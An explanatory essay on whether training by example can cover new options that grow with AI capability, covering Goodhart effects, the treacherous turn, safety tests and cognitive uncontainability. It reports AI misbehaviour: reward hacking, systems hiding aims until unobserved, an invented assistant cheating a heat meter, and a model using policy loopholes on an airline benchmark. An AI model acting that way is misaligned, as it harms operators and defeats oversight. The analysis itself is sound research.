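# New options created by growing AI capability, and whether training examples can cover them

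## Training by example, and three ways an option can be new

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems teach good conduct mainly by example. Over hundreds of thousands of cases, they show a system what a good answer looks like or score the answers it produces. A very capable system may find plans, technologies and strategies that no human has thought of, so nobody can have shown it the right behaviour for them. Some researchers conclude that training by example cannot determine how the system will act in those cases. Others reply that new plans are made of familiar parts, and that what the system learned about the parts carries over to the whole. The dispute is part of the study of *alignment*, which means that a system acts as the people responsible for it intend, or in line with their values.

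### How examples shape conduct

A language model, the system behind current chat assistants and software agents, first learns to predict text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then shape its behavior in a second stage, called post-training. Few developers publish the data they use, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the full recipe for a family of models. The figures below come from the smaller of the family's two reasoning models.

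Post-training starts with imitation. The model receives a prompt and a good answer, and training makes that answer more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early and widely copied recipe in which human labellers supplied these demonstrations. Olmo 3 learned from 2,268,468 demonstrations, and other language models wrote most of the answers. About 72% of the demonstrations cover mathematics, science and code, and 4% cover safety.

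Reward comes next. In the 2022 recipe, labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeller would prefer one answer to the other, which amounts to:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A leads by 2 points, labellers should choose it about 88% of the time. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review of the field, documents a failure called reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores without giving good answers. Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers.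 Ettinger and colleagues did this with 200,000 pairs. A strong model had written every preferred answer and a much weaker one every rejected answer, so each label depended only on which model wrote the answer, and nobody had to compare the two texts.

Much of the scoring is now automatic. Olmo 3's last training stage used 104,869 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. For mathematics, a program compares the model's result with a reference answer. For code, it runs tests. For instructions, it checks each stated constraint, and for chat, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. Open-ended professional work often needs a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, used rubrics to train models on medical, legal and financial questions. Their medical reward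 is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the criteria are worth +5, +3 and −4, an answer that meets the first and last scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

Graders like these are a partial exception to the claim that people can't label an option nobody has thought of. A set of tests will pass a program that works in a way no programmer had considered, as long as the model writes that program during training. But tests check only what someone designed them to check, so a program that also copies users' passwords to a public server will still pass if no test checks for that.

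Developers also train models to follow written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of principles, and developers train on the revised answers. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, and trains them towards it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how short examples mark the boundary of each principle. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The answer that follows the Spec supplies the plan, while the one that violates it first demands an ethical justification. Anthropic has its Claude models generate training material from their "constitution": documents about it, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that follow it and rankings of possible responses.

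So the model receives principles largely as more examples. Documents that discuss the constitution are a partial exception. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, also trained models on such documents, in the same way as pretraining on ordinary text. A general statement such as "do not undermine human oversight" can apply to a plan that its writers did not foresee. But a model that learns to predict the statement does not necessarily act on it, and Kutasov and colleagues found that a combination of principles and demonstrations worked best.

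Feedback on conduct itself always applies to particular cases. Plesner and colleagues express the goal of reward training as maximizing the average reward over responses to prompts from the training set. A prompt outside that set, or a response the model never tried, contributes nothing to the average.

### Options, and what lies outside the examples

An *option* is a course of action that a system can both think of and carry out. For example, lowering the heating at night is an option for a home assistant only if the assistant can think of doing so and is connected to the thermostat. The *option set* is all the options a system has at a given time. It grows with intelligence, knowledge and material means, so a software update or access to a bank account can enlarge it.

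*Context disaster*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment theory, gives the standard illustration of why growth in capability matters. Suppose developers train a system to make people smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by doing its tasks well. A stronger version could administer heroin, or stretch people's mouths with steel fingers. The goal is the same in both versions, but the best way of reaching it changes because the stronger system has more options. The example is deliberately crude and should not be read as a forecast, but it shows how a flaw in what a system learned can stay hidden while the system has few options.

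*Generalisation* is the way behaviour learned on training examples extends to cases outside them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of a language model on identical statements of taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these tastes by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese examples fitted both values equally well, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy adopted.

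A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. In Arbital's analogy, random draws from one barrel support a statistical guarantee about later draws from that barrel but not about draws from a second barrel, though we may still learn a good deal about the second if the two are alike. A distribution shift is *self-generated* when the system causes it through its own discoveries and actions. For example, a home assistant that persuades the household to install a heat pump must then manage a kind of house it never saw in training.

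The definition of alignment also matters once a system faces situations its training examples don't cover. Plaut distinguishes a definition by goals (the system's true aim matches the designer's) from a definition by behaviour (the system acts as intended in a given situation). If a paperclip factory's control system has learned to make as many paperclips as possible, but not to obey the law, it will still behave as intended wherever it has no chance to break the law. By the behavioural definition, it is aligned in those situations. People want to know whether it will still behave well once it has a chance to break the law.

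People who work on training AI models think it cannot cover every case. OpenAI states that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors", Kutasov and colleagues say much the same of misaligned actions, and Plaut adds that the world keeps producing situations that did not exist at training time. The current disagreement is about how far training generalizes beyond the cases it covers.

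### Three grades of newness

People who argue about "new options" often mean different things by the phrase. A single example can illustrate the differences. A household gives an AI assistant control of the radiators, access to the meter and the power to pay bills, and asks it to cut heating costs. Its developers trained it on cases clearly labelled good or bad. Lowering the temperature at night and comparing tariffs were labelled good, and switching the heating off while a frail grandparent is at home was labelled bad.

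An **unlabelled option** is one that no training example covers, though people may know of it. For example, the assistant could let the flat go nearly cold and rely on heat that leaks through the walls from the neighbours. Landlords know this trick, but the developers never included it in the examples. A person could decide in a few minutes whether it counts as thrift or as sponging on the neighbours. The remedy is to add more examples. There will always be another gap, but each one takes little work to close once somebody points it out.

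An **unconceived option** is one that no human had thought of before the system found it. Nobody can describe a real one before it is discovered, so the example here is invented. The assistant could find that opening and closing the radiator valves in a certain rhythm makes the heat meter record too little, a trick that no engineer or fraudster had ever thought of. Once somebody explained the trick, it would be easy to see that it cheats the supplier, but nobody could have written a training example of it beforehand. More examples of the usual kind help only if what the assistant learns from them, perhaps from cases about honesty with bills, carries over to the new option.

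Handling this grade requires foresight. People can search for such plans before the assistant acts, or they can teach it something broad enough to cover plans they failed to imagine. Arbital calls a plan that the search misses an "unforeseen maximum", meaning a best way of meeting the stated goal that the designers did not see coming. How much a missed plan matters depends heavily on the damage done by its first use. If the meter trick costs the supplier forty euros before someone notices, the developers add an example and the option becomes an ordinary labelled one. But if the first use does irreversible damage, adding an example afterwards is too late to prevent it.

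An **incomprehensible option** is one that people could not judge even when shown it and helped to understand it. Suppose the assistant proposes a web of several thousand linked contracts with energy suppliers, insurers and the assistants of other households, whose terms adjust to one another every hour. It predicts that the heating bill will fall by half. The family reads the summary and hires a lawyer and an energy economist. After a month, none of them can tell whether the household has taken on a ruinous risk, or who will pay for the saving. (An extreme version, in which people could not even recognise the plan as a way of reaching the goal, goes by the name of strong cognitive uncontainability.)

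More examples don't help here, because whoever labels them would be guessing. Foresight is not enough either, since the household already has the plan and still cannot evaluate it. The household needs a procedure that helps people soundly judge plans too complicated for them to assess unaided.

The grades do not follow a simple order, because each is measured against something different: the training data, everything humans have thought of, and what humans can judge with assistance. A person could think of the web of contracts, for example, and it would then be incomprehensible but not unconceived. An option can also change grade. Better tools for analysing contracts might let a lawyer assess this one in an afternoon.

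### Problems that resemble new options

A system can go wrong with an option it has used many times if the setting is unfamiliar. Plaut describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a figure runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end the system collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the figure ran past it to the right-hand wall, still clearing gaps and dodging enemies. The system had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Every move in the test had been available in training. The home assistant would fail in a similar way if it switched off the spare-room radiator, as it always does, when a guest's baby was sleeping there.

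The boundary depends partly on how an option is described, since "switching off the radiator beside a sleeping baby" could count as a separate option. In practice, it helps to ask whether people could have staged the case. They can move a coin or put a baby in the spare room and see what happens, but they can only do this for options they have thought of.

Hidden aims are a separate problem. Suppose the assistant already knows that the family would object to the meter trick, wants to use it anyway, and waits until nobody looks at the logs. Arbital, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls this a "treacherous turn" and distinguishes it from the case of new options by what the system expects. In both cases people expect good results while the system is weak. A system that lacks the later options also expects good results, whereas a deceptive one already expects an outcome that people would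 reject. More examples do little against deception, because the system already knows the right answer and is holding back the behaviour people would reject. Good conduct in small tests is also weak evidence. On Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research, compares it to asking a suspected con man for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, before a billion-dollar deal on Wednesday, because he will hand them over whether or not he is honest.

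The two problems can occur together. A system may find a new option, work out that people would forbid it, and only then start to hide its interest. The problems still need separate treatment, because an entirely honest system can mishandle an option that its training never covered.

### What a judge of such a system has to decide

Before trusting the home assistant, or a far more powerful system, with a wide set of options, someone must decide whether it will act as the people responsible for it would want when it meets an option that no example covered. The first step is to state the premises of the pessimistic argument separately, so that each can be checked. The next is to find out whether capable systems reach options that nobody had thought of. If they do, those options may still be new combinations of known elements, which affects how much the training examples settle about them. Where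 the examples leave the matter open, good motives might carry over even though specific lessons do not, and tests on present models can show how often that happens. If doubt remains, the practical problems are to make a system detect that an option is new and hold back, and to get useful human judgement on an option that people cannot understand.

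## Setting out the argument so that each step can be checked

People usually state the pessimistic argument in a sentence or two, which makes its assumptions hard to see. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion. "Criterion" here means whatever a system has learned to use to rank its options.

1. As a system becomes more capable, its option set widens.
2. Some of the added options have no labelled example.
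3. Training fitted the system's criterion only to the old, narrower set.
4. The system keeps that criterion and picks whichever option ranks highest in the wider set.
5. So the option it picks may be bad.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. Premise 2 is hard to dispute, since even the people who train these models agree that examples can't cover everything. Premise 3 is roughly right for any one round of training, though developers can label some of the new options and train again. Premise 4 is an idealisation. It fits a system that searches widely for the best plan more closely than one that settles for the first acceptable plan.

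The word "may" makes the conclusion weak. Firms promote managers without any guarantee that they will handle a bigger budget well. Anyone deciding whether to trust a system needs to know how likely it is to choose badly, which the premises don't address.

### What nobody could demonstrate, a system might still learn

The argument often seems stronger than it is because its wording shifts from "nobody could have demonstrated the right behaviour on this option" to "the system could not have learned the right behaviour on this option". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A child who has practised small sums can add two twelve-digit numbers that nobody has added before, because the practice taught a rule that covers them.

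Closing the gap takes three further premises: several rules fit the examples about equally well, those rules disagree about the new option, and nothing else steers the system towards the intended rule. Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a similar argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They accept that a model generalises correctly if its inductive bias (its built-in leaning towards some rules over others that fit the same data) matches the structure of the world, but add that only a small fraction of the rules that fit a finite set of examples are correct. We can't infer much from that fraction alone about which rule a model will learn, because training doesn't pick at random from the rules that fit. In the cheese experiment, models trained on identical examples learned different rules depending on the documents they had been given beforehand.

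Arbital argues that we shouldn't expect a system to correct its criterion just because it gets smarter. If the home assistant has a false belief about the boiler, its predictions will fail and it can learn from them, but caring about a low bill rather than an honest one need not make any of its predictions fail. This is a reason to doubt that the system will adopt the intended rule by default, but it doesn't show that training failed to teach that rule in the first place.

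### "Context disaster" and its formula

Arbital's entry *Context disaster* gives the fullest statement of the argument. It asks how surprised we should be, from 1 to 10, if a system that behaved well during development produced bad outcomes once it was more capable. According to Arbital, people who expect alignment to be difficult would answer around 1.

If the lack of a statistical guarantee, which the two barrels illustrate, were enough reason to doubt a prediction, nearly every prediction would be in doubt. Nobody can prove that electrons will have the same mass next year as last year, but everyone rightly expects that they will. Arbital therefore accepts that a worried person needs a specific reason to think the barrels differ, and offers the growing set of options as one.

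A longer version of the smile story shows how this could unfold. Before the system thinks of heroin, it gains control of some simple robots and discovers tickling. The programmers change its criterion to rule out smiles produced that way, and the trouble seems to be over. But the patch has blocked only one way of acting on the flaw, so heroin still scores well when the system reads about it in an encyclopedia. (In the story, the system also remembers the patch and hides its interest in heroin. That part concerns deception, which the argument from new options doesn't need.)

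Arbital also puts the argument into symbols. Let U be the score that the system's criterion gives an option, and let V be the option's true value to people. V is 0 if people never run the system at all, so a negative V means they would have been better off without it. Let Π₁ be the narrow option set and Π₂ the wider one. Then:

- π₁ is the option in Π₁ with the highest expected U.
- π₂ is the option in Π₂ with the highest expected U.
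- "More options, more problems" occurs when E[V | π₁] > 0 and E[V | π₂] < 0.

E[V | π] is the average value V would have if the system carried out π. Both lines use the same criterion and differ only in the set. In Arbital's full version, the programmers and the system both predict that π₁ will turn out well. Later the system estimates that E[V | π₂] is negative but carries out π₂ anyway, because it ranks options by U.

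In an invented example with the home assistant, U is the monthly saving in euros that its criterion assigns to each option, and V measures everything that matters to the people affected.

| Option | Set | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heating as it is | narrow | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the temperature at night | narrow | 12 | 10 |
| Switch to a cheaper tariff | narrow | 20 | 18 |
| Turn the heating off with a frail grandparent at home | narrow | −50 | −80 |
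| Heat the rooms before the daily price peak | added | 30 | 27 |
| Work the valves so that the meter records too little | added | 45 | −60 |

In the narrow set, U and V rank the four options in the same order, so no test on those options would reveal a fault. The assistant switches tariff, and V is 18. In the wider set, it picks the meter trick, and V is −60. If the assistant had discovered only the price-peak option, widening the set would have raised V from 18 to 27. Growth in capability can therefore help or harm, depending on where the errors in U lie.

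The formula describes a kind of failure without showing that it is common. For that, we need to know something about those errors.

### More options can also mean better results

Part of the problem is Goodhart's law, from economics, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Paying programmers by the line of code, as IBM once did, makes the number of lines an even worse measure of useful work. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* combines this law with a statistical effect familiar from auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. The winner is probably someone who overestimated. In the same way, a system that picks the option with the highest U tends to pick one whose U is too high. The more options it considers, the larger the average overestimate.

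A larger overestimate doesn't necessarily lead to a worse outcome. Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a case where picking the top-scoring option works well.

Suppose each option's score U is its true value V plus an error, where V and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Because V and the error have the same variance, half of any given score is true value on average and half is error. If m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the expected top score among N options is √2 × m, and the expected true value of the top-scoring option is m/√2.

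| Number of options | Expected top U | Expected V of that option | Expected best V in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

With a million options, the system overestimates its choice by 3.44, compared with 1.09 when it has ten. Goodhart's Curse is worse, but the choice is more than three times as good. The system always misses the best available option, but that is trivial. *The reverse Goodhart problem*, an online essay, points out that pursuing V directly serves V better than pursuing a stand-in, which is a tautology. The claim that V eventually starts to fall is separate, and it isn't true of every stand-in.

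So premises 1 to 4 can all hold while a wider option set makes the system steadily more useful.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of V and have much heavier tails than V, the expected V of the options that reach the required score falls back to the average over all options as that score rises without limit.

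For example, suppose V is still standard normal, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Among a million options, the largest error is typically around 100, while the largest V is about 5. The option with the largest error therefore gets the top score, and its V is that of an option picked almost at random. By this calculation, the expected V of the chosen option is about 0.4 with a thousand options and about 0.04 with a million. With normal errors, it was 3.44 with a million.

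*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested this pattern in simulations of best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With normally distributed errors, true quality kept rising up to the largest N tested, 512. With clearly heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell at each of six levels of correlation between score and quality. A stronger correlation made the fall later and smaller but did not prevent it. With only slightly heavy tails, quality was still rising at 512. The theory predicts a fall at some larger N, which a developer could not have seen from those runs alone.

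*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this to give a rough warning about how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of the candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

In the calculation above, the average option has V = 0, so a system that falls back to the average is roughly as useful as no system. Its choice amounts to a random draw, so it does harm if the average option does harm. The theorem doesn't show that the average option does harm, so this is an additional premise. It seems plausible for a system with wide powers over a household's money or a power grid, because there are usually more ways to damage a working arrangement than to improve it.

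### Larger errors among the new options

Heavy tails aren't necessary if the criterion is accurate on some options and imprecise on others. Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. The errors are all normal with mean zero, but the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten.

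The pessimistic argument depends on a case close to this one. The first five actions resemble options from the labelled region, where training has made the criterion precise, and the other five resemble added options, where the criterion is mostly guesswork. The difference in value matters as well as the difference in precision, because if the uncertain actions were also worth $10, choosing one by luck would do no harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar result for answers that are either right or wrong. Even when scores are normally distributed, more sampling can make results worse if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers.

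Uneven errors can also limit the benefit of selection without causing harm. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where V is standard normal and the criterion scores every option exactly, except those with V between −1 and 1, where it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre options when their errors are large and positive, so the average V of the options that reach a required score never rises above 1, however high that score is.

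### Errors that favour bad options

An error can also be systematic, in the sense that the criterion tends to overrate bad options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when V and the error are both normal but related. For options that score above a high threshold m, the expected V is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of V, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them. A negative c means that worse options tend to get more generous scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, in which case V keeps rising with m. For V to fall instead, c must be below −a, and that is possible only if b is larger than a. So in the normal case, harm requires errors that vary more than the true values do and also run strongly against them.

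If that relation held for every option, however, the system would already choose badly from the narrow set, and early tests would reveal it. For bad choices to appear only after the set widens, the criterion must fail on the new options in a way it didn't on the old ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V, yet the expected V of the top-scoring options falls without limit. The errors have their heaviest tails where V is lowest, so the highest scores come mainly from the worst options.

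El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. They scored 100,000 versions of the system with a test that underestimated this drift. Across versions, the correlation between test score and true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best version reached 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they don't present it as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that the correlation across all candidates can be fairly high even when the top-scoring candidate is poor.

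This failure can also occur without randomness. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless case in which a model predicts past outcomes accurately on average but recommends the most extreme level of a treatment, where the true benefit is zero. The model can be accurate overall because extreme cases are rare in the data, but its recommendation gives everyone the extreme level.

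### When the result is worse than doing nothing

The formula requires V to fall below zero, not just below its peak. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives conditions for this in a model where the criterion leaves out some of the things people value. Suppose we value happiness x and beauty y equally, limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and the criterion counts only happiness. A system that maximises the criterion ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total value of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. The criterion, the options and the final choice are the same in both cases, so whether the system does harm depends on how much happiness and beauty there was at the start.

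Neth calls the decisive condition "Actual Balance". It holds if the world now contains some of a good that the criterion ignores, and every achievable world with the minimum of that good would be worse than the present one. This seems true of many goods, such as privacy or clean air. The result also helps explain why capability matters, since a weak system may be unable to trade away much beauty even if its criterion ignores it. But the result concerns the long run and a criterion that ignores something entirely, whereas a trained system may give most human concerns some weight.

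### What is known about the errors of real criteria

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of a small and a medium-sized open reward model. When the medium-sized model scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores were approximately normal. A targeted search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. These results are mildly reassuring, but they note that earlier experiments had found that quality fell under strong optimisation against reward models. They suspect that errors in practice are related to V, and if so, light tails give no guarantee.

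Maier and colleagues make the strongest claim, calling the harmful regime a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems because errors can grow along any dimension that training left unconstrained. They also hold that nobody can measure the tails of those errors, since nobody can write V as a formula. The "default" is therefore a judgement about what the errors are probably like, and the theorems establish only what would follow if that judgement is correct.

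The argument therefore needs another premise between 4 and 5, that the criterion's errors among the added options are large or systematic enough for a bad option to score highest. This premise would let the conclusion change from "may be bad" to "is likely to be bad". Most of the real disagreement is about whether it is true.

### Danaher's objection: test the system first

In the version of the "safety test objection" that Arbital quotes from the legal scholar John Danaher, developers can test a system in a constrained environment before they release it, and if they test rigorously, they can make sure it poses no threat to humanity's existence. A similar objection is that, instead of relying on confinement, careful engineers can watch systems while they are weak and let only the well-behaved ones become strong.

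For new options, the reply follows from the heating table. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the assistant ranks options by V or by the flawed U. In the narrow set, both kinds of assistant switch to the cheaper tariff. A pass is therefore equally probable either way, and the odds are still even after a thousand passes. The flawed assistant passes without pretending, because the test lacks the option that would make the two assistants choose differently.

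Passing narrow tests still provides some evidence that an assistant's criterion is sound. If the tests would expose half of all flawed criteria, a pass would raise the tester's confidence from 50% to 67%. Repeating the same tests would not raise it further, but adding options to them might. A tester who includes the meter trick can tell the two assistants apart immediately, but has to think of the trick first.

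Deception calls for a different reply, because a deceptive system could pass even a test that contained the option. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, objects to the consequences of that reply. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons beyond our understanding, so suffering that looks pointless may not be. Danaher thinks Bostrom's "treacherous turn" blocks the step from "seems safe" to "is safe" in much the same way. If we take this idea seriously, a self-driving car might already be hiding its abilities. Danaher thinks we can either treat this as absurd and revise the idea, or accept it and conclude that people should stop AI research altogether. He complains that people in the debate give outlandish possibilities great weight merely because they are possible.

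Yudkowsky answers that this is the ordinary kind of suspicion people apply to con men, and that it does not rule out other evidence. For example, developers could record a system's reasoning from the start and look for its first thought of concealing something.

Danaher's complaint applies to the weak conclusion that a system's choice "may be bad". It applies less to the version with the added premise about errors, because people can investigate that premise without assuming a hidden motive. They can list the tools, money and permissions that a system will have in use but didn't have in testing, add them a few at a time, and check whether V keeps pace with U. This works for options that people can stage, but it can still miss a downturn that starts beyond the largest set they try, as in the simulations where quality was still rising at 512 options.

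## Finding out whether capable systems reach options nobody had thought of

The meter trick in the heating table is invented, so it is not evidence that real systems find options nobody had thought of. A system's options could grow without including any that people had missed. For example, if the home assistant gains access to the family's bank account, it can pay the electricity bill, which anyone would expect. But there are theoretical reasons to expect systems to find options that people had missed, and in a few cases they seem to have done so.

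### Cognitive uncontainability

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot think of everything it might do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives superior intelligence as the classic cause. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns this into a short proof. Suppose a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy notes that the proof doesn't rule out statistical forecasts that beat chance. It also doesn't show whether any of the decisions are new. In chess, for example, a beginner can list the few dozen legal moves in a typical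 position without knowing which one Deep Blue will choose. The pessimistic argument depends on some options being missing from the list.

*Strong* cognitive uncontainability comes closer to describing options nobody had thought of. People fail to recognise the agent's plan as a solution because it relies on facts they don't know. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cool water from a river, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure.

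The observer in this story sees only the sketch, with no explanation or demonstration. A demonstration would convince anyone that the machine cools a room. So the air conditioner was an unconceived option in the eleventh century, but not necessarily an incomprehensible one. Judging whether to use a machine can be much harder than seeing that it works. Twentieth-century engineers understood refrigeration well, but they filled cooling machines with ozone-damaging gases for about four decades before chemists recognised the damage in 1974.

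Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's main arguments for and against strong uncontainability. One argument for it is that some domains, such as human psychology, are rich and poorly understood, and past discoveries of ways to exploit human psychology often came as a surprise. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, although humans were the same species in both, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

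People understand some domains, such as chemistry, well enough to expect that certain things are beyond any agent. Even an arbitrarily smart one should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The absence of visible aliens is also weak evidence about the limits of the most powerful agents, since it would be harder to explain if, for instance, faster-than-light travel were possible.

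The historical argument is weaker than it seems. People got from river water to air conditioners by experimenting and building industries over centuries, not by becoming more intelligent, so a system that thinks fast but cannot experiment would lack much of what produced that progress. The arguments against uncontainability also have a gap, because they limit what a system can achieve but are little help in predicting how it might achieve something possible. For example, knowing that chemistry can't turn lead into gold doesn't help us list every way a family could lower its heating bill.

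Uncontainability fails in a small enough domain. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 positions, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital adds that this holds only while the player is confined to the game. If it could turn its transistors into a radio and pay a bystander to punch the opponent, its options would extend to the whole world. Developers can make use of this by limiting what a system can do. A home assistant that can only choose among nine temperature settings may make an odd choice, but not one the family has never considered. Once it has internet access and a bank account, nobody can list all its options.

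A system that is less competent than people overall can still produce surprising plans if it searches where people rarely look. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. We therefore can't assume that only very advanced systems will find options nobody had thought of.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals would normally advise against playing. Commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000.

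The move surprised professional Go players in general. Any of them could have named the point where it was played, since a Go board has only 361, but they hadn't recognized that the move was good. It counts as an unconceived option if "thinking of" an option means taking it seriously. Otherwise, it was only underrated. Professionals could see what the move accomplished before the game ended, though they went on studying AlphaGo's style for years.

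### A way around an airline's rules

A more recent case comes from τ²-bench, which tests AI agents with simulated customers. In its airline tasks, the agent must follow a written policy that forbids changing the flights in a basic economy booking. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of the model, describes how the model got around this rule. Under the policy, any passenger can change cabin, and passengers in the other cabins can change flights, so the model upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight. The test marked this as a failure because, according to Anthropic, the solution was "unanticipated".

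The announcement calls the solution legitimate, but the model's system card, a longer technical report from Anthropic, describes "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also reports a second trick, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one on the grounds that this was not a "modification". When Anthropic reworded the policy to explicitly rule out every path to a modification, the model stopped using these tricks.

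The word "unanticipated" is only partly right. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited a version of the test from June 2025, five months before the model's release. In one task, the answer key required the agent to upgrade the cabin and then change the flight, so whoever wrote that answer had already thought of the trick. In another task that depended on the same clause, the key required a refusal. Models from three other developers also found the trick in Cao's runs. In *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that human airline staff have done such things for him in exactly this situation.

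Some of the people who wrote the test had not labelled this option, though some travellers already knew about it. The option is easy to understand, but whether the model should have used it is less clear. Mowshowitz considers it aligned behaviour unless the airline has told the agent to follow the spirit of the rules, while the system card treats it as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the rules.

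### Weaknesses in cryptography

The cases from cryptography in 2026 are stronger. Encryption and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that would take attackers an impractical amount of work to solve. A method that needs much less work gives whoever has it a new strategic option, such as reading secret messages or forging signatures. Exploiting a weakness becomes an option only when somebody can think of it, even though the weakness is as old as the mathematics. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found "have always existed".

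Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks that researchers found using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). For its smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process.

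People contributed little to the search itself. Willison (2026) reports that the model worked for about 60 hours and that the researchers mainly encouraged it not to give up. In one message, they told it they were not looking for low-hanging fruit.

How quickly people could check the results depended on the type of attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post from the following day, calls the HAWK attack extremely easy to verify. The code runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can see whether it recovers the key. The AES result is subtler. A computer can check a formal proof, as with many recent AI results in mathematics, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem matches the intended claim. Even when a recovered key proves that an attack works, it doesn't explain why.

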